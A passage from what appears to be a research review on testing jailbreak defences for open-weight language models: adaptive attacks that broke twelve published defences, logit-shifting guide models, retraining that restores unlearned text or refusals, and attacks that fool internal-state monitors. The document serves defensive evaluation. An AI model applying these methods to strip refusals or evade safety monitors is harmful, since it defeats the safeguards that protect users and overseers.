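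A larger problem is that these methods work only if the provider controls how the model runs. A downloaded model receives no updates unless its user installs them, and an attacker has no reason to do so. The attacker can also leave out the expert, the inserted marker or the classifier. These methods therefore do little to protect downloaded models, which are the most exposed to decoding-time jailbreaks.

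Developers of open-weight models have to adapt their defences before release. A developer who also runs a hosted version could collect attacks on it and add them to the training set for the next open release.

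## Tests against attackers who adapt

Attackers can study published weights for as long as they like, so tests before release need to include attackers who know the defence and adapt to it. Few published tests include such attackers.

### Why a reused attack makes a defence look stronger

An attack is usually the result of a search. The attacker tries many prompts or logit shifts on one model and keeps whatever works best. Training a defence changes the model, so the attack that worked best before may now work badly while another works well. Let $\text{ASR}(\theta, a)$ be the attack success rate of attack $a$ on a model with weights $\theta$. If $a_0$ is the best attack on the undefended model and $\theta_1$ stands for the defended model's weights, then

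$$\text{ASR}(\theta_1, a_0) \le \max_{a}\,\text{ASR}(\theta_1, a).$$

Testing a trained model only with the attack that worked best before training can underestimate how often an attacker who adapts will succeed. Suppose two attacks succeed 60% and 50% of the time on the original model, and 5% and 50% of the time after training. A test that reuses the first attack shows a drop from 60% to 5%, but an attacker who switches to the second still succeeds half the time.

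Representation Rerouting (circuit breakers), one of the defences in the DOOR comparison, resisted most prompts built for the undefended model but failed against an attack adapted to it. Zhao and colleagues tested it on requests from the HarmBench benchmark, reusing GCG and AutoDAN prompts they had built for the undefended model. GCG succeeded 4.5% of the time and AutoDAN never did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also used HarmBench but adapted their attack to the defence, and it succeeded 100% of the time. The two tests used different kinds of attack and may have used different versions of the defended model, but these differences hardly explain a gap of more than 95 points.

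Reused prompts can also succeed more often on a defended model than on the model they came from. The same AutoDAN prompts succeeded 57.8% of the time against TAR, the defence meant to survive retraining, almost three times their rate on the original model. A reused attack gives a lower bound on the danger, and the result doesn't show how far below the true figure that bound is.

### The precedent from image classifiers

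Researchers faced this problem earlier when defending image classifiers against adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for people to notice that cause the classifier to mislabel it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven made it hard to calculate which change to an image would mislead the classifier most, but the misleading images still existed. New attacks that got around this obstacle broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

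Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The designers of these defences had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks, so passing its designers' own adaptive tests doesn't guarantee that a defence is robust either.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) studied nine defences that adapt during use by changing the input or the model for each image. They found that none was significantly better than a good fixed defence, and some weakened the underlying model while requiring more computation. These were image classifiers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a system such as TIM, which trains a language model on the jailbreaks it detects. But it is a reason not to rely on the tests by TIM's designers, which used streams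 of existing attacks.

Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training gave meaningful robustness for images when the attacks were optimised inside the training loop, but only against the kinds of attack used there. Similarly, in DeepRefusal, training against one simulated attack did little against another. These results support putting logit shifts into the training loss, but they also suggest that doing so would give little protection against other kinds of attack.

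### Twelve defences after adaptation

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored an attack to each of twelve published defences. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Where the defence acts | Defence | ASR after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the model | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
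| Training of the model | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training of the model | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | every case tested |

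Under a benchmark's fixed attacks, the rate had been 2% for MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% for the two defences that restate or mark the user's instructions.

An automated search for attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any information about its design and 95% of the time with full information. In a competition, more than 500 people collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them. A defence that withstands an automated attack may therefore still fail against a determined person.

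Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, faced jailbreaks in these tests. The other ten faced prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. StruQ, for instance, failed when an attacker got the model to print a chosen phrase, which is very different from getting detailed help with a crime. All the attacks worked through text, so the results also don't show how well a trained defence resists someone who shifts the model's logits. But a person who runs downloaded weights can change both the prompt and the logits, so a defence that fails against prompt attacks alone also fails against that person.

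Circuit Breakers also failed against Schwinn and Geisler, who reached an ASR of 100% on both released models, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). Their attack, which alters the numbers representing the input text, came from the defence's original evaluation and needed only three changes. The paper calls adaptive testing a prerequisite for credible safety claims. It also cites Bailey and colleagues, who searched for attacks that produce a harmful answer while keeping the model's internal state similar to its state for harmless text. These attacks regularly got past defences that monitor the internal state. Any-Depth Alignment and TIM both rely on a classifier that monitors this state, so they need to be tested against such attacks too.

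### How researchers tested the trained defences

The table covers the main training objectives for which the choice of attack matters most.

| Defence | Attacks | Rebuilt for the defended model? | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Changed sampling settings, guide model | Rerun on it, but no new guide reported | Phrase list |
| DOOR and W-DOOR | Harmful prefixes, optimised prompts, multi-turn conversations | No | GPT-4o-mini |
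| Deflection | One logit attack | No | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| JPU | Jailbreak prompts, optimised suffixes, changed sampling settings | Large prompt set fixed, others not reported | Not named |
| PRISM (retraining test) | Further training on the forgotten text | Yes | Automatic scores for recalled text |

The test of gradient ascent was partly adaptive because a guide-model attack adds its shift to whatever logits the defended model produces, so the attacker needs no new search to get some effect. The attack still worked about nine times in ten, even though the shift came from guides that were not adapted to the defence.

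The attack in the deflection study suppressed refusal words. Rachidy and colleagues had trained their model to protect itself without refusing, so it no longer depended on those words. Qi and colleagues' harmful-prefix training, the defence they compared it with, does depend on them. Deflection's lower attack success rate shows that it withstands this attack better, but not that it is harder to break in general, because nobody designed an attack for the deflecting model.

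Wang and colleagues trained JPU against a simulated attacker that kept changing its prompts, but tested it mainly on a fixed set of about 70,000. The set covers 50 harmful requests, so each one appears in roughly 1,400 versions. An ASR of 4.4% on Llama 2 therefore means an average of about 60 successful prompts per request, and 12.2% on Llama 3 means about 170. The successes are probably spread unevenly across requests, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. The share of requests broken by at least one prompt would be much more informative than the average ASR, and it could be close to 100% on these figures.

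The DOOR study's multi-turn test has a similar limitation. A real attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. Zhao and colleagues generated the conversations with the undefended model and then gave the same ones to every defended model, so the attacker never adapted to the defended models' replies.

Judges can also disagree about those conversations. Zhao and colleagues kept only conversations that had ended in a harmful answer from the undefended model, according to the tool that generated them. Yet in the final test, GPT-4o-mini counted only 52.1% of them as successful attacks on the undefended Llama and 55.4% on the undefended Gemma. Random variation between replies could explain part of this gap, but the two judges probably also reached different verdicts on similar replies. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool automatic judges, which are models too, and they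 checked their own successful attacks by hand.

Adapting an attack can take little work. Xie and colleagues broke their own defence, DeepRefusal, on Llama 2 more than a third of the time just by measuring the refusal direction again in the defended model. They deserve credit for running this test, because without it DeepRefusal would have looked perfect against this attack.

### When the attacker retrains the model

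Anyone with the weights can also train the model further. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined two defences meant to survive this, including TAR. They found that the protection could depend on small details of the retraining, even the random order of the training examples. A safeguard that survives one retraining run may therefore fail in another with slightly different details. The researchers recommend claiming durability only against a precisely described attacker.

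Unlearning research has a standard test of this sort, called a relearning attack. The researcher takes a model that has forgotten some text, trains it on a small part of that text, and measures how much of it the model recovers. Yan and colleagues did this with 100 samples from the Harry Potter books, a quarter of the sampled material. In each cell of the table, the first number is the score for knowledge the model should have forgotten, and the second is the score for knowledge it should have kept. RMU is a method that scrambles the model's internal representations of unwanted text, and RMU-LAT adds a simulated attacker to its training.

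| Method | Before retraining | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain loss | 0.0, 30.3 | 0.0, 6.0 | 32.3, 59.6 |
| RMU | 10.9, 14.9 | 47.8, 66.4 | 53.2, 65.9 |
| RMU-LAT | 6.0, 46.4 | 49.3, 72.1 | 47.5, 71.2 |
| PRISM | 0.0, 49.6 | 0.0, 38.9 | 37.5, 61.8 |

NPO and PRISM seem completely durable after 50 steps, but after 100 both models have recovered much of what they had lost. A researcher who stopped at 50 steps would have reached the wrong conclusion, and an attacker can run another 50 with almost no extra effort.

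The score for retained knowledge matters as much as the score for forgotten knowledge. At 50 steps, the NPO model scored zero on forgotten knowledge but also knew very little of what it should have kept, so the zero reflects a damaged model more than a durable defence. Plain gradient ascent is the extreme case. In the paper's main relearning test, it had by far the lowest score for forgotten knowledge after 100 steps, at 2.1. This was because the model hardly worked, and its score for retained knowledge was only 2.6.

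PRISM's score for the exact wording of the books also depended on the retraining data. It was 6.8 after 100 steps in the main test and 13.3 in the test with 100 samples.

A model could relearn these passages from the retraining data. Deeb and Roger (2024) ruled this out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others that the model couldn't infer from them. Retraining still recovered 88% of the model's accuracy before unlearning, so most of the information had remained in the weights.

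These experiments concern facts and passages, but a jailbreak defence mainly needs to preserve refusals, which may be even easier to undo. In the tests of Any-Depth Alignment, a little harmless fine-tuning undid most of a model's harmful-prefix training.

An attacker can also combine retraining with logit shifts. Suppose a defence gives a model a margin of 12, and an attacker's guide can shift the logits by 8 before the text becomes incoherent. The attack succeeds about 2% of the time. If a short round of retraining reduces the margin to 7, the same shift succeeds about 73% of the time, although the retrained model still refuses 99.9% of requests without the shift. A test of retraining alone would count that model as safe. Developers should therefore measure how large a shift the model withstands after 10, 50 and several hundred steps of retraining.

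### A fair test for shifted logits

None of the studies above tests a trained defence against an attacker who knows about the defence, rebuilds the guide and tries a range of strengths. The following design would do so.

The attacker should first vary the attack's strength, because a single setting can produce almost any result. Suppose a defence cuts ordinary compliance from 1% to 0.1%, and refusal depends on one position.

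| Shift towards complying | ASR before the defence | ASR after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 13% | 47 points |
| 8 | 97% | 75% | 22 points |
| 12 | 99.9% | 99.4% | less than 1 point |

Every row uses the same defence, which adds 2.3 to the margin and so raises the shift needed for an ASR of 50% from 4.6 to 6.9. This half-success shift measures the defence better than the ASR at one strength does. Researchers should report it in logits, as the change in log-odds at the first few positions, because a strength of 1 produces a different shift with each guide. They should also vary the temperature, because raising it shrinks a margin that comes only from larger logits.

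Testing a range of strengths also checks the attack itself. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner advised testing image defences with attacks that can change the image without limit, which should always succeed. Likewise, a strong enough shift should remove almost all refusals, whatever the defence, because it can exceed any finite margin. If refusals persist, the code may contain an error or the shift may point the wrong way at some positions, and in either case a better attack probably exists.

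The attacker must also be free to build a new guide after learning the defence. One guide could be trained on different data, and another could be built from small models that have received the same defence. If possible, different people should build the guides and the defence. The attacker then chooses the best guide and strength on one set of requests, and the researchers report results on another, because using the same set for both would favour settings that worked by chance and overstate the attack's success.

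Judges should rate an answer's content on a graded scale, without relying on refusal words. People should check a sample of the ratings for both the defended and original models, because a defence can change the style of the replies. Deflections and fake answers are especially hard to judge from style alone.

The harm also needs a comparison with the guides alone, since an attacker already has those. If $H$ is the average harm rating, $g$ a guide and $s$ the strength, the attacker gains

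$$\max_{g,s} H(\text{model}, g, s) - \max_g H(g).$$

The two maxima are separate because the attacker can use a different guide in each case. Suppose a weak guide scores 1.5 alone and 3.0 when it steers the large model, while a strong guide scores 3.4 alone and 3.5 with the model. An attacker who has both guides gains only 0.1 from the large model, but one who can build only the weak guide gains 1.5, so the paper should report both figures.

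Ability and over-refusal belong in the same table, measured on the same weights with unshifted logits. Otherwise a model that refuses nearly everything, as PRISM's did on XSTest, could rank first. Two defences are easiest to compare when researchers tune them to the same over-refusal rate and then measure each one's half-success shift.

Finally, a low ASR is imprecise when it is measured on few requests. If an attack fails on all 100 requests in a test, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. JPU's ASR of 1% under changed sampling settings was measured on 100 requests, so it is also compatible with a true rate of 5%.

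Even a test like this can't prove that a defence works. Nasr and colleagues say that, at best, an evaluation fails to show that the defence is broken, and that such a failure is stronger evidence when the attackers were skilled and well equipped.

### What a higher cost is worth

Designers of defences can reply that this standard is too strict, since few of them claim that their method is unbreakable, and a defence that takes effort to break still stops most attackers. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They describe filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers, and they gave their own attackers large amounts of computing power to find out whether a defence could fail at all. But they also argue that a defence offers no real computational barrier if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

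There is room to make decoding-time jailbreaks take more effort. In its original setup, GCG sends about 256,000 queries to the model to find one short suffix. A guide-model attack runs the large model once per answer, after someone has trained a small guide. Many attackers would give up if a defence made them do anything like as much work as GCG requires.

How much this helps depends on the attacker's other options. The cost of getting a harmful answer of a given quality is the cost of the cheapest route:

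$$C = \min(C_{\text{shift}},\, C_{\text{retrain}},\, C_{\text{other model}}).$$

Suppose, using invented prices, that shifting the logits costs \$50, retraining the large model costs \$2,000, and no other model gives an equally harmful answer. A defence that raises the cost of shifting the logits to \$500 makes the attack ten times as expensive. One that raises it to \$50,000 makes the attack only 40 times as expensive, because the attacker would retrain the model instead. If an equally capable model without the defence is available for \$60, either defence adds only \$10 to the attacker's cost.

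Attacks also become easier after the first success. Someone who builds a guide that beats the defence can publish it, and later attackers then only need to run the models. An estimate of the effort an attack takes should therefore separate the one-time work of breaking the defence from the compute needed for each further answer.

Measuring how much a defence hinders attackers takes an experiment with people. Several independent teams would each get a fixed budget, a description of the defence, and either the defended or the undefended model. The researchers would record the money, computing time and working hours each team needed to reach a set level of harm on new requests, using any method. The ratio between the two groups' medians for each of these would measure the defence's real contribution. For a hosted model, the researchers should also record how many attempts an attacker can make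 before the provider notices and closes the account.
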